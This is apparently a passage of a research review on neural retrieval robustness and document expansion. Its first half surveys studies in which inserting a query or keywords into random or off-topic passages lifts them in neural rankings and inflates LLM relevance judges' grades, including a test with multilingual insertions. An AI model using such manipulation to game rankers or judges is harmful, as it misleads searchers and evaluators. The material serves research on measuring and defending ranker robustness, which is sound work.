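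|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 0.4 / 1.6 | 17.5 / 42.9 | 2.3 / 9.5 | 43.5 / 74.6 |
| BGE-large | 0.0 / 1.4 | 12.0 / 34.0 | 3.5 / 18.6 | 38.6 / 73.4 |
| E5, unsupervised | 6.8 / 18.4 | 14.6 / 37.5 | 20.4 / 43.1 | 47.8 / 72.2 |
| MiniLM | 13.0 / 36.9 | 24.7 / 50.9 | 8.9 / 35.9 | 20.2 / 48.0 |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6 / 26.6 | 29.3 / 61.2 | 10.5 / 33.8 | 32.8 / 65.6 |
| MonoT5-large | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 16.7 / 44.5 | 39.0 / 72.8 |
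| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.6 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.8 |

Inserting the query once rarely takes a random passage to the top of a dense ranking. BGE-base ranked such a passage first in 2 of 485 attempts. With three insertions, it ranked about one in six of the random passages first, above even passages that assessors had graded perfectly relevant. The version of E5 fine-tuned on labeled data put none of the random passages in its top five after one insertion, but 46.8% of them after three.

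Dense retrievers probably respond to repetition because they represent the whole passage with one vector. A six-word query makes up about a tenth of the text after one insertion into a typical passage, and about a quarter after three. As that share grows, the passage becomes more like a repeated query copy, whose vector should lie close to the query's. A ranker that compared only meanings would also favor the passage somewhat more with each insertion, so this effect alone doesn't prove a lexical shortcut.

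Inserting the query once was enough to lift some random passages to the top of the cross-encoders' rankings, even though these models process the query and passage together and could in principle detect that the passage doesn't answer the question. MiniLM ranked 13.0% of the random passages first and more than a third in the top five. RankT5-base was the most resistant of the four, ranking 1.9% first and 8.5% in the top five.

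Tamber and Lin left late-interaction and learned sparse models for later work. Both could be quite vulnerable, judging by their scoring formulas. A late-interaction model scores a passage using only the best match for each query token, so the museum sentences would lower the score only by changing the context of the inserted words. In a learned sparse model, words with no weight in the query add nothing to the score, so they don't directly lower it.

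### The full question has more effect than its keywords

Inserting the full query lifted passages more than inserting only the keywords. After three insertions into random text, MonoT5-base ranked 29.3% of passages first with the full query and 19.8% with the keywords. For BGE-base, the figures were 17.5% and 6.6%. The keywords lack only words such as *why*, *do* and *in*. The full query takes up more of the passage, which could explain part of the gap, but the rankers may also be responding to a recognizable question.

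The query's position also mattered, at least for cross-encoders. When the query was inserted once into random text, MonoT5-base ranked 26.6% of passages in its top five with the query at the start, 15.3% with it in the middle and 3.7% with it at the end. RankT5-base was an exception, ranking passages in its top five most often when the query was in the middle. Four of the five dense retrievers ranked passages with a single insertion that high too rarely to compare positions. The fifth, the unsupervised E5, did so most often with the query at the end of random text but at the start of scrambled text, with no obvious explanation.

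Inserting the query at the start may work better because many web pages put a question in a heading and answer it underneath. A passage that opens with the searcher's question is then likely to answer it, and a cross-encoder could learn this from its training data. That would be a different shortcut from counting shared words. Alternatively, these models may simply give more weight to the start of a passage. Tamber and Lin found some support for this when they inserted a random sentence into each ranker's own top passage. MonoT5-base still ranked the altered passage first in 16.7% of cases when the sentence was at the end, but in only 0.4% when it was at the start.

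### Why does scrambled text often do better?

Most of the neural rankers scored the query plus scrambled text higher than the query plus a fluent passage on another subject. With the query inserted three times, BGE-base put 74.6% of the scrambled passages in its top five, against 42.9% of the fluent ones. BM25 would score the two kinds the same, so the number of matching words can't explain this difference.

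Tamber and Lin say the reason isn't entirely clear, but they suggest that the inserted query words influence the score more when the text around them isn't coherent. This explanation fits dense retrievers well. The museum passage has a definite subject, which pulls its vector away from the query. Random words have no common subject, so the question is the only coherent thing for the vector to represent. A cross-encoder might similarly score the museum passage lower because opening hours and ticket sales are signs of a different subject that nonsense lacks. MiniLM doesn't fit the pattern, since it ranked random text first slightly more often than scrambled text.

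Neither kind of network was trained on many strings of random words, so the results for fluent random passages better indicate how these rankers treat real web text.

### Size and subject matter

Larger models weren't consistently less affected by inserted queries. With one insertion into random text, MonoT5-large ranked 4.5% of passages first and MonoT5-base 7.6%, but with scrambled text the larger model did worse, ranking 16.7% first compared with 10.5%. BGE-large did a little better than BGE-base after three insertions, but after one insertion into scrambled text it put twice as many passages in its top five. Differences of two or three percentage points mean little because the 485 passages come from only 97 queries.

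Retriever size may matter more for other kinds of disturbance. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, found that larger Qwen3 retrievers tended to be more robust. They tested reworded and misspelled queries, and passages optimized by an algorithm to mislead the retriever. They didn't test plain query insertion, so it's unclear whether newer dense retrievers built on large language models resist it better than BGE and E5 do.

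The dataset affected the results much more than model size did. Tamber and Lin repeated the test on five other datasets, with one query at the start of random text. MonoT5-large ranked the altered passage first in 98.9% of cases on CLIMATE-FEVER, 85.2% on SciFact, 74.6% on the finance dataset FiQA, 50.8% on the health dataset NFCorpus and 14.8% on TREC-COVID. BGE-large reached 18.1% on both CLIMATE-FEVER and SciFact but no more than 3.5% on the others.

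The queries in CLIMATE-FEVER and SciFact are factual claims, which Tamber and Lin think may explain the high rates. The error is also less clear-cut for these queries, because an inserted claim makes the passage assert something about the topic, whereas an inserted question adds no answer. In SciFact, the task is to find research that bears on the claim. But the form of the query can't fully explain the high rates, because FiQA has ordinary questions and its rate was also high. Perhaps the altered passage faces less competition in FiQA than it does for the Deep Learning queries, which have dozens of relevant passages each that a random passage must outscore to come first.

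### Passages that are already on topic

The same insertion has a much stronger effect on a passage that is somewhat relevant. Tamber and Lin took passages that a ranker had placed fifth and added the query to the start of each. BGE-large then ranked 54.6% of them first, and MonoT5-large 71.1%. These passages had only four others to overtake, so we would expect them to reach first place more often than random ones.

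When the researchers put the query in front of passages that GPT-4o had given grade 2, it raised 46.0% of them to grade 3 and lowered about 6%, though the information in the passages was the same. So an inserted query can affect GPT-4o's grades when the rest of the text is on topic, even though GPT-4o never gave a high grade to a random passage with the query at the start.

Inserted queries are fairly easy to detect. Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to distinguish altered passages from ordinary ones, and on the Deep Learning data each missed at most 0.1% of the query insertions. On the other datasets, one missed up to 2.2% and the other up to 11.6%. The rankers' weakness therefore probably comes more from their training than from any difficulty in recognizing the pattern.

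### How far does a low-ranked passage rise?

The table above counts only passages that reach first place, so a passage could climb from last place to twentieth and the table would record no effect. The best source on how far passages climb is *Query+*, a simple baseline in research on ranker robustness that puts the query in front of a passage and changes nothing else.

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, tested query insertion on the same MiniLM cross-encoder that Tamber and Lin later tested. MiniLM reranked BM25's top 1,000 passages for each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries. For each query, they then altered five of the passages ranked 51 to 100 and the five ranked last.

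| Effect of putting the query in front | Passages ranked 51–100 | Five lowest-ranked passages |
|---|---|---|
| Rose in rank | 100% | 100% |
| Reached the top 50 | 99.2% | 78.3% |
| Reached the top 10 | 86.9% | 47.8% |
| Average rise | 70 places | 955 places |

MiniLM had ranked the bottom passages at about position 998 on average. Inserting the bare question moved them to about 43 on average and brought almost half of them into the top ten. BM25 had retrieved these passages, so they weren't random texts and must have shared at least one word with the query.

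Every one of these passages rose, so MiniLM scored each altered version above the original. If the differences exceed the threshold δ, the pairwise preference score is +1. Yet the same model ranked only 13.0% of Tamber and Lin's random passages first. A model can therefore score altered passages above the originals very consistently but rarely rank them first. This may also be true of the dense retrievers, for which Tamber and Lin don't report the size of the rise.

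People notice these insertions more readily than the ranker penalizes them. Chen and colleagues asked annotators to mark passages as normal (1) or manipulated (0). Unaltered passages averaged 0.69. Passages with the query in front averaged 0.36, the lowest of any method compared, although each average comes from only 32 passages.

A more recent paper, *From Association to Causation* (2026), also found that a reranker favored keyword-stuffed documents. It tested eight themes, each with one document that contained the answer and two distractors stuffed with keywords. A cross-encoder with 568 million parameters ranked the distractors higher, at 2.06 on average, than the answer, at 2.63. This was hardly better than ranking by plain similarity, which gave 2.00 and 2.88. Eight themes are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that a fairly large trained reranker can have it.

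### Some gains have other causes

A passage can rise in rank after an insertion for reasons unrelated to the query's words. MonoT5 places the query and passage in a fixed template that contains a few other words. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, found that adding these template words to passages could raise their rank whatever the query was. BM25 gave no such advantage, and other neural rankers were generally less affected than MonoT5. Some unrelated control words also raised passages, so a gain from a meaningless addition isn't necessarily due to overlap with the query or to the template.

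This makes experiments with very small insertions harder to interpret. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) added a single word to passages among BM25's top 100. They chose the word whose vector was closest to the average of the query's word vectors, so it was related to the query but didn't have to occur in it. With the word at the start, 44% to 57% of passages rose, depending on the reranker and the year of the queries. The average rise was 4 to 9 places.

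But a change that moved passages up and down at random would also raise about half of them, and the study did not test an unrelated word for comparison. The average rise is better evidence of a real effect than the share of passages that rose. Karmakar and colleagues also found that passages at about positions 40 to 80 were the easiest to raise. They suggest that passages near the top already score close to the maximum, while those at the bottom are too far from the query's subject for one word to help. In Chen and colleagues' test, inserting the full query did raise passages at the bottom.

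### LLM relevance judges

The near-zero rates for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 seem to conflict with an earlier study in which query words strongly influenced LLM judges' labels. Alaofi and colleagues started with real passages that the judges had wrongly labeled relevant. GPT-4's false positives contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for the passages it correctly rejected. All nine models showed a difference in this direction, but such a comparison can't separate the effect of the words from that of the topic.

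They therefore inserted queries themselves, using two kinds of base text. The first was 100 words drawn at random from a corpus of American English, with one such text for each of 53 queries. The second was a set of 50 real passages that both the assessors and the judge in question had labeled non-relevant. They inserted either the whole query at a random position or each of its words separately at random positions.

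The nine judges were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and a smaller and a larger model from each of Anthropic, Cohere and Meta. The researchers ran each judge with three prompts. The basic prompt described the four grades and asked for a number, the rationale prompt asked for an explanation first, and the utility prompt asked how useful the passage would be for writing a report. The researchers took 0 as the correct grade for every altered passage, so the mean absolute error they measured equals the average grade.

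With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave grade 3 to about 26% of the nonsense texts that contained the whole query (about 14 of 53). It made fewer such errors with the other prompts, and also when the query words were scattered. With real non-relevant passages, GPT-4 gave a grade above 0 more often, but under the basic prompt that grade was usually 1. Grade 1 isn't obviously wrong for these passages, because search systems had retrieved them for the query and some may well be on topic.

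GPT-4o was highly resistant to inserted queries, especially in nonsense texts. A judge's agreement with human assessors only roughly predicted its resistance; the correlation between agreement and error was −0.68 across all combinations of judge and prompt. Alaofi and colleagues also tried inserting a sentence that claimed the passage contained the exact answer. On nonsense texts, this sentence had no effect on GPT-4 or most of the other large models, although GPT-4 often judged a passage relevant when the query alone was inserted.

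### Do the two studies really disagree?

GPT-4o is the only model tested in both studies, in versions a few months apart, and it resisted query words in unrelated text in both. The worst figure comes from GPT-4, which Tamber and Lin didn't test. The prompt can't explain the difference between the studies, because Tamber and Lin used the earlier study's basic prompt, with which GPT-4 made its most serious errors on nonsense.

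The studies' different thresholds partly explain the difference in their results. Tamber and Lin counted only grades 2 and 3 as errors, so a judge that gave every altered passage grade 1 would have an error rate of zero in their study and a mean absolute error of 1 in the earlier study. The base texts also differ. The earlier study took its non-relevant passages from search results for the same query, whereas Tamber and Lin used random passages from the whole collection. Their test with grade 2 passages shows how much larger the effect of an inserted query can be when the text is already on topic.

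A judge that resists one kind of insertion may not resist a very similar one. When Tamber and Lin put keywords at the end of scrambled passages, Llama-3.1 gave 22.3% of them grade 2 or 3, compared with 1.2% when the same keywords were at the start.

### Newer judges and inserted answers

Two 2026 studies tested other, mostly newer judges. All of these judges were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's strongest models.

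Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, took passages that both the assessors and the judge had labeled non-relevant and put one sentence in front of each. They compared an answer that used none of the query's content words, a sentence that only listed those words, and the query itself. For the query *do goldfish grow*, the answer said that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives. The comparison tests whether word overlap or an actual answer has more effect on the judge.

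Gemma-3-4B gave most passages grade 3 when the inserted sentence was the query. The four judges mostly gave grade 1 or 2 to passages with an inserted answer, and hardly ever grade 3. Grade 2 is reasonable here, because it is meant for answers hidden among other material, and a reader also has to work out that an orange cyprinid is a goldfish. But there is no good reason to grade a passage with only the question higher than one with the answer, as Gemma often did. Qwen-3-8B mostly gave grade 0 when the sentence only listed the query's words. Inserting the query itself also had relatively little effect on the grades from Qwen and Mistral-7B.

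Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, inserted query phrases into passages from the 2022 Deep Learning track. The rate of false positives, in which a judge overestimated relevance compared with the assessors, went from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. (In its text, the paper gives slightly lower starting rates of 19% and 23%.)

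Vo and colleagues also inserted the phrases in seven other languages. With Thai phrases, the false-positive rate was 30% for GPT-OSS and 35% for Qwen. A phrase in Thai script shares no written words with an English query, so it would not raise the passage's BM25 score, yet it affected these judges about as much as the English phrase did. The judges may be recognizing the question's meaning across languages, in which case at least part of the effect is not due to term overlap. However, they report no control with an unrelated Thai sentence, so some of the increase might come from foreign text of any kind.

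## How does document expansion work, and why does it help word-matching rankers?

Document expansion adds queries to a passage before anyone searches. A model generates them from the passage's text, to give a text like the chlorophyll passage the words people are likely to type when they need it. Query injection instead adds the searcher's own words, whatever the passage is about.

Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known method, doc2query, in *Document Expansion by Query Prediction*. It works as follows:

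1. Collect pairs of a query and a passage that answers it, such as those in MS MARCO's training set.
2. Train a network to generate the query from the passage, one word piece at a time.
3. Use the network to sample several queries for every passage in the collection. At each step it picks the next word piece at random from the *k* likeliest ones, so repeated runs give different queries. The original version sampled ten per passage.
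4. Append the queries to the passage as ordinary text, with no marker between the two.
5. Index the longer texts and rank them with BM25 as usual.

In step 2, training minimizes the loss

$$L=-\sum_{i}\log P(q_i\mid q_1,\dots,q_{i-1},d)$$

where *q_i* is the *i*-th word piece of the real query and *d* is the passage. The loss falls as the network gives a higher probability to what a person really typed. Every training pair contains a relevant passage, so the network never gets an example of a question that a passage brings to mind but doesn't answer.

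Document expansion does all its neural computation before the search. In the original experiments, BM25 took 50 milliseconds per query on the plain passages and 90 on the expanded ones, while adding a BERT reranker took about 3,400.

### One passage, before and after

One MS MARCO passage gives the hottest, coldest and wettest months in Washington DC, with temperatures and rainfall, but never uses the word *weather*. Doc2query generated the query "weather in washington dc" for it.

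Excluding very common words, the passage has 25 terms. The collection average is about 40, according to Mackenzie, Trotman and Lin (2021), in *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations*. Suppose the ten sampled queries add 35 terms, including *washington* ten times, *weather* six times and *temperature* three times. These counts are invented. Suppose the other passages also gain 35 terms on average, which raises the collection average to 75. With *k*₁ = 1.2, *b* = 0.75 and a rarity weight of 6.9 for every word, each word contributes the following to the passage's BM25 score.

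| Query word | Occurrences before | Score before | Occurrences after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| washington | 1 | 8.2 | 11 | 13.9 |
| temperature | 1 | 8.2 | 4 | 12.1 |
| weather | 0 | 0 | 6 | 13.0 |
| sunshine | 1 | 8.2 | 1 | 7.5 |

Expansion raises the passage's score for the search *weather in washington* from 8.2 to 26.9, mostly by adding the word *weather*, which the original passage didn't contain. For *what is the temperature in washington*, the real query that MS MARCO pairs with this passage, the score rises from 16.3 to 26.0. The passage already contained *temperature* and *washington*, and expansion only repeated them.

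The sampled queries don't repeat *sunshine*, so the added length lowers its contribution from 8.2 to 7.5. The loss is small because BM25 divides a passage's length by the average, which has also grown. If the system expanded only this passage, *sunshine* would drop to 5.7. Passages that were already long even benefit. An 80-term passage goes from 2 times the average length to 1.5 times, which raises the contribution of a word that occurs once from 4.9 to 5.7.

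Expansion also makes words less rare, an effect not included in the table. Mackenzie and colleagues counted 30.1 different terms in the average MS MARCO passage before expansion and 51.1 after, an increase of 70%. If the number of passages containing *weather* also grows by 70%, the word's rarity weight falls by the logarithm of 1.7, from 6.9 to about 6.4.

### The gains on MS MARCO

The doc2query paper tested the method on about 6,900 MS MARCO development queries, using MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank counting only the first ten positions, and recall@1000, the share of relevant passages that reach the top 1,000. Later the same year, *From doc2query to docTTTTTquery* (Nogueira and Lin, 2019) replaced the original network, which had been trained only on the query–passage pairs, with T5, which had already been trained on large amounts of text.

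| Text that BM25 searches | MRR@10 | Recall@1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 0.184 | 0.853 |
| Passages and 10 doc2query queries | 0.215 | 0.893 |
| Passages and 5 T5 queries | 0.259 | 0.929 |
| Passages and 10 T5 queries | 0.265 | 0.939 |
| Passages and 40 T5 queries | 0.277 | 0.947 |
| Passages and 80 T5 queries | 0.278 | 0.945 |

With ten queries each, the T5 version improves MRR@10 by 0.081 and the original by 0.031. Nogueira and Lin attribute the larger gain to pretraining rather than model size. A small T5 with about as many parameters as the original network generated queries much closer to the real ones. It scored 0.18 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, while the original scored 0.088. A large T5 gave no better rankings than the medium-sized one they used.

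Adding more generated queries helps, up to about 40 per passage. Generating five for each of the 8.8 million passages took about 40 hours on one of Google's TPU chips and cost $96. At that rate, 40 queries per passage would cost about $770, which is cheap, but doing the same for billions of pages would be expensive.

Higher recall gives a reranker more relevant passages to choose from. When Nogueira and colleagues added a BERT reranker, MRR@10 was 0.365 with candidates retrieved from plain passages and 0.375 with candidates retrieved from expanded ones. Most of that system's ranking quality evidently comes from the reranker, but the better candidates still help a little.

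The improvement doesn't depend on MS MARCO's sparse labels. *Doc2Query--* (Gospodinov, MacAvaney and Macdonald, 2023) reports that adding forty T5-generated queries to each passage raised BM25's nDCG@10 on DL 2019 from 0.499 to 0.626.

### Repeating words and supplying new ones

About half of the words in doc2query's output are stop words, such as *what* and *is*. Of the remaining words, 69% already occur in the passage and 31% are new. The T5 version has nearly the same split, 67% to 33%.

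Document expansion can add new words to a passage, which addresses vocabulary mismatch, or repeat words already there, which changes their weights. For example, a good passage about Washington's climate may mention Washington only once. If ten added queries all name the city, BM25 gives *Washington* more weight relative to incidental words like *daily* or *hours*.

Nogueira and colleagues measured each effect by appending only the new words or only the copied ones. The table gives MRR@10 for their experiment and for a later one that repeated it with T5's queries and also measured recall.

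| Text that BM25 searches | Original model, MRR@10 | T5 version, MRR@10 | T5 version, recall@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.853 |
| Passage and new words | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.907 |
| Passage and copied words | 0.197 | 0.221 | 0.893 |
| Passage and all predicted words | 0.215 | 0.277 | 0.944 |
| Predicted queries without the passage | not measured | 0.263 | 0.927 |

Copied words improve the top of the ranking more, but new words bring more relevant passages into the top 1,000. This is what we'd expect if new words mainly help BM25 find passages it would otherwise miss, while copied words help it rank passages it would find anyway.

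The two kinds of words also help more together than separately. In the T5 version, new words alone add 0.011 and copied words alone add 0.037, but both together add 0.093. The reason is unclear, but new words on their own may distort the counts. If *weather* occurs six times and *washington* still occurs only once, the passage looks like it is about weather in general, and a search for the weather in Washington may return passages about other cities. Copied words would correct this by raising the count of *washington* as well.

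Most of the added text is repetition. Mackenzie and colleagues found that T5 expansion lengthened the average passage more than fivefold, from 39.8 terms to 224.7, but only 21 of the 185 added terms were new to the passage. The index grew only from 661 to 1,036 megabytes because repetition takes up little space. A search index needs just one entry, with a count, for each different word in a passage.

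In the last row of the ablation table, BM25 searches only the predicted queries, without the passages, and loses only 0.014. Much of the improvement therefore comes from comparing the searcher's query with other queries, which tend to use similar words. This index contains hardly any answers, but BM25 can still find good passages because the generating model had already processed each passage and produced questions that the passage was likely to answer.

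### A dense retriever that never gets the passage

In *Learning Query-Space Document Representations for High-Recall Retrieval*, Salamat, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023) tried the same replacement with a dense retriever. They generated 20 queries for each MS MARCO passage with T5, discarded the passage and trained a retriever to match real queries to the generated ones. For comparison, they trained the same kind of retriever on the full passages. Both started from DistilBERT, a small version of BERT.

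Recall@10 was 0.529 with generated queries and 0.546 with full text. A set of 20 questions therefore preserves nearly all the information this retriever uses to find a passage. Like BM25 over predicted queries, the retriever indexes only a list of questions, so it can't check whether a passage contains the answer and depends on the generating model having produced the right questions.

The two versions found partly different passages. Both had 5,461 of the same relevant passages in their top 100, while 505 appeared only in the query version's and 465 only in the full-text version's. When Salamat and colleagues merged the two rankings, recall@10 rose to 0.573. But two retrievers trained on identical text from different random starts would also disagree about some passages, and merging their rankings might help too. The study doesn't include that comparison, so it's unclear how much of the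 gain depends on the generated queries.

The relative gain from merging was largest on the queries that neural rankers usually get wrong. On the hardest of these, recall@10 rose 19%, from a very low 0.087 to 0.104.

### Generated queries that the passage doesn't answer

An MS MARCO passage describes barley as one of the first cultivated grains and mentions its uses in Tibet and medieval Europe. From this passage, the T5 version of doc2query generated *where does barley originate* and *where was barley first grown and eaten*. Both questions are on topic, but the passage answers neither, so Gospodinov and colleagues gave each a grade of 1 on the DL 2019 scale. They gave *where is barley grown* a 2.

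Appending a question that the passage can't answer raises the passage's BM25 score for searches on that question. The expansion model is likely to generate such questions because its training data contain many questions about the origins of things and no examples of questions to avoid.

Sampling produces more irrelevant queries because it sometimes picks less likely words. On product descriptions from Walmart's website, a relevance model classed 4.8% of sampled queries as irrelevant, compared with 2.9% for beam search, which looks for the most likely word sequences. Nogueira and Lin still got better rankings from sampling, presumably because the more varied queries add enough useful words to make up for the extra irrelevant ones.

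Doc2Query-- (the two minus signs are part of the name) removes the worst queries before indexing. A neural relevance model, such as a cross-encoder, scores each generated query against the passage it came from. The system then appends only the queries that reach a threshold *t*:

$$d'=d+\{\,q\in e(d): s(q,d)\ge t\,\}$$

Here *e*(*d*) is the set of queries generated for passage *d*, and *s*(*q*,*d*) is the relevance model's score. One threshold applies to the whole collection, so some passages may keep nearly all their queries and others may keep none.

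The best filter was a cross-encoder based on ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, which kept the top 30% of queries. Starting from 80 queries per passage, it had these effects:

| | All 80 queries | Top 30% only |
|---|---|---|
| MRR@10, development queries | 0.279 | 0.323 |
| MRR@10, second development set | 0.267 | 0.316 |
| nDCG@10, DL 2019 | 0.627 | 0.670 |
| nDCG@10, DL 2020 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Index size | 1.41 GB | 0.95 GB |
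| Time per query | 30 ms | 23 ms |

The second development set is the fairer test because the researchers used the first to choose the 30%. The differences on DL 2019 and DL 2020 aren't statistically significant, but with only 43 and 54 queries, significance tests could easily miss a real improvement.

The benefit depends on which queries remain, not just on how many. Keeping 30% of 80 queries leaves an average of 24 per passage, but Nogueira and Lin got an MRR@10 of only 0.272 with 20 unfiltered queries. The filter's extra computation doesn't explain the result either. When Gospodinov and colleagues used that computing time to generate more queries instead, the unfiltered versions still did worse than the filtered ones.

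In the running example, suppose the model generates *why do leaves change color in fall* ten times for the chlorophyll passage and ten times for the photo passage, which is likely enough given how often it copies. If both expanded texts have average length, the chlorophyll passage's score rises from 0 to about 54, but the photo passage's score rises from 33 to about 55, so the chlorophyll passage still ranks lower even though it is the better one. If a filter removes the question from the photo passage alone, that passage scores between 33 and 39, and the chlorophyll passage easily outranks it.

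But the filter has to detect that the photo passage only repeats the question. MonoT5, another filter in the study, is the kind of cross-encoder that Tamber and Lin could mislead by putting the query at the start of a random passage. Since the photo passage opens with the question, MonoT5 might well keep the question for that passage. A filter that relies on a lexical shortcut would remove the wrong queries and keep the misleading overlap.

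### When is the added overlap real evidence?

After expansion, BM25 still only counts words, so any improvement in ranking must come from information added by the model that generated the queries. Inserting the same query into every passage would increase overlap but wouldn't help BM25 tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Doc2query helps because it adds *weather* to the Washington passage but not to the museum passage.

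A match with an appended query is therefore evidence of relevance to the extent that the original passage answers that query. The passage does answer *weather in washington dc*, since it describes the weather without using the word. It doesn't answer *where does barley originate*, so a match with that query reflects only the words that expansion added. BM25 raises the passage's score in the same way in both cases. The improvement in average scores shows that the helpful additions outweigh the harmful ones across many searches, but it can't show whether a particular match is evidence of relevance.

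Document expansion is partly meant to add words that the passage lacks, so checking whether the added words occur in the passage isn't enough. A detail from outside the text isn't always an error. *Query Generation with Direct Preference Optimization for Document Expansion in E-commerce Search* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toy called Arcee, a character from the *Transformers* films. The language model Mistral 7B generated the query "transformers motorcycle figure" for it, although the product title doesn't mention motorcycles. Arcee turns into a motorcycle, so the word helps shoppers find what they want.

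The same kind of addition would be much less useful for barley, because a reader with a question needs the text to state the answer, while a shopper only needs the product to have a property. A model might know where barley was first grown and add the right region to the passage's index entry, but a reader who opened the passage still wouldn't find the answer there.

### Expansion with larger models

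Li and colleagues developed their system for Walmart's online store, where it now handles all search traffic. It filters out bad queries and also tries to keep the generator from producing them. They first collected 64 million product-query pairs, leaving out those in which the product text already contained the whole query, and trained a T5 model to generate queries on about four fifths of them. A relevance model then labeled the generated queries, and they trained the generator further with direct preference optimization, using pairs of one good and one irrelevant query for the same product. This makes the good query more likely and the irrelevant one less likely, relative to the model's starting point.

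For a drinking bottle meant for pigeons and parrots, the earlier model generated "pig waterer" and "dog waterer for small dogs", while the new one generated "automatic water dispenser for pet". On 1,000 products judged by human annotators, preference training halved the number of irrelevant queries, and a filter brought the total reduction to 64%. The average number of query words that weren't in the product title also fell, from 6.0 to 4.9 per product, which is a modest loss of the vocabulary that expansion is supposed to provide.

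The store indexes only the expansion words that are missing from the product text, in a separate field. This gives up the reweighting effect and uses expansion only to address vocabulary mismatch. Compared with the store's previous doc2query model, the new system raised nDCG@5 by 0.93% and the share of search sessions in which shoppers added something to their cart by 0.36%. The 0.17% effect on sales value wasn't statistically significant.

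Other systems prompt a general-purpose language model instead of training one to predict queries. In *EnrichIndex*, Chen, Wolfson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write a summary of each text, a statement of its purpose, and 20 questions with answers. They indexed these separately and ranked texts by a weighted sum of the scores.

The effect on BM25 depended heavily on the material. In three collections of database tables, average recall@10 rose from 40.6% to 55.2%. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of technical questions that take some reasoning to connect to the relevant document, recall@10 fell from 17.3% to 16.0%, though recall@100 rose slightly, from 35.7% to 36.8%. Database tables often have terse or specialized column names, so a plain description adds missing words. In BRIGHT, a question about a programming problem may need a document on a general principle, and rewording the principle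 doesn't necessarily add words that describe the problem.

The loss on BRIGHT was avoidable in principle, because giving the added texts a weight of zero would have restored the original ranking. Chen and colleagues chose the weights using separate validation data, and apparently the best weights there weren't the best for the test questions.

A ranker that already handles differences in wording gains less from document expansion. Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023) found in *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail* that expansion with language models helps weaker retrievers but generally harms stronger ones. For that reason, *Doc2Query++* (Kuo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) appends generated queries to the text for BM25 but keeps them in a separate index for dense retrievers.

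## Why do the same added queries lower the scores of many neural rankers?

Suppose a model generates four queries for the chlorophyll passage, including *why do leaves change color in fall*, and a search system appends them to the text. The passage answers the searcher's question as well as before. BM25 now scores it much higher, but many neural rankers score it lower.

MacAvaney and colleagues found this in one of their text-altering probes. They used the T5 version of doc2query to write four queries for each of the 9,260 judged passages of DL 2019, and compared each expanded passage with the original. They ran the same test on 6,589 pairs from ANTIQUE, a collection of answers to open-ended questions. In a companion probe, they added a sentence that wasn't relevant to the query. The table gives pairwise preference scores, which are positive when the altered passage tended to score higher.

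| Ranker | Four queries, DL 2019 | Four queries, ANTIQUE | Non-relevant sentence, DL 2019 | Non-relevant sentence, ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +0.34 | +0.34 | −0.03 | +0.25 |
| Word Mover's Distance | +0.45 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Boosted trees | +0.41 | +0.32 | +0.20 | +0.31 |
| SBERT | +0.33 | +0.17 | +0.34 | +0.38 |
| BERT cross-encoder | −0.22 | −0.42 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| T5-base | −0.54 | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.28 |
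| T5-large | −0.60 | −0.68 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| EPIC | −0.63 | −0.13 | +0.11 | +0.47 |
| ColBERT | −0.50 | −0.10 | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| ANCE | −0.47 | −0.37 | +0.39 | +0.41 |

(Word Mover's Distance compares two texts by how far apart their words lie in a space of word vectors. The boosted-tree ranker, from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, combines many decision trees that use features such as word overlap.)

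The first four rankers mostly scored the expanded passages higher. The other six, all neural networks trained on MS MARCO, mostly scored them lower on both datasets. For T5-large, −0.60 means the expanded passage scored clearly lower in at least 60% of the pairs.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. ColBERT's and EPIC's scores were much closer to zero on ANTIQUE than on DL 2019, while the BERT cross-encoder's score was nearly twice as negative on ANTIQUE. BERT's −0.22 on DL 2019 is also only about two standard deviations from zero, judging by how much its scores on such probes varied with the training seed.

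In the companion probe, adding an irrelevant sentence tended to raise the scores of the same six rankers, so they don't simply penalize any text that follows a passage. MacAvaney and colleagues think the extra length alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because these models showed little preference for longer passages in other comparisons. Shared words may explain some of it on ANTIQUE. A passage's BM25 score can rise only when the added sentence contains words from the query, and BM25's +0.25 implies that many of the sentences did. On DL 2019, all six neural rankers still preferred passages with the added sentence, but BM25 did not.

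### A lower score doesn't mean a worse ranking

The probe compares an expanded passage with its own original, but a search engine that expands its whole collection never ranks those two versions against each other. It ranks the expanded chlorophyll passage against the expanded photo passage. Suppose a cross-encoder scores these passages 6 and 5 before expansion and 5 and 4 afterward. If the drops exceed the threshold δ, the pairwise preference score is −1, the worst possible, even though the ranking hasn't changed. If the photo passage's score instead fell to 2, expansion would lower both scores but widen the gap between the better passage and the worse one from 1 to 3.

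The lower scores matter only if relevant passages lose more than their competitors do. MacAvaney and colleagues don't break down the probe's results by relevance grade, and nearly three quarters of the DL 2019 passages have grade 0 or 1. Some losses may even be appropriate. Queries generated for the museum passage would be about opening hours and tickets, which makes it even clearer that the passage isn't about leaves.

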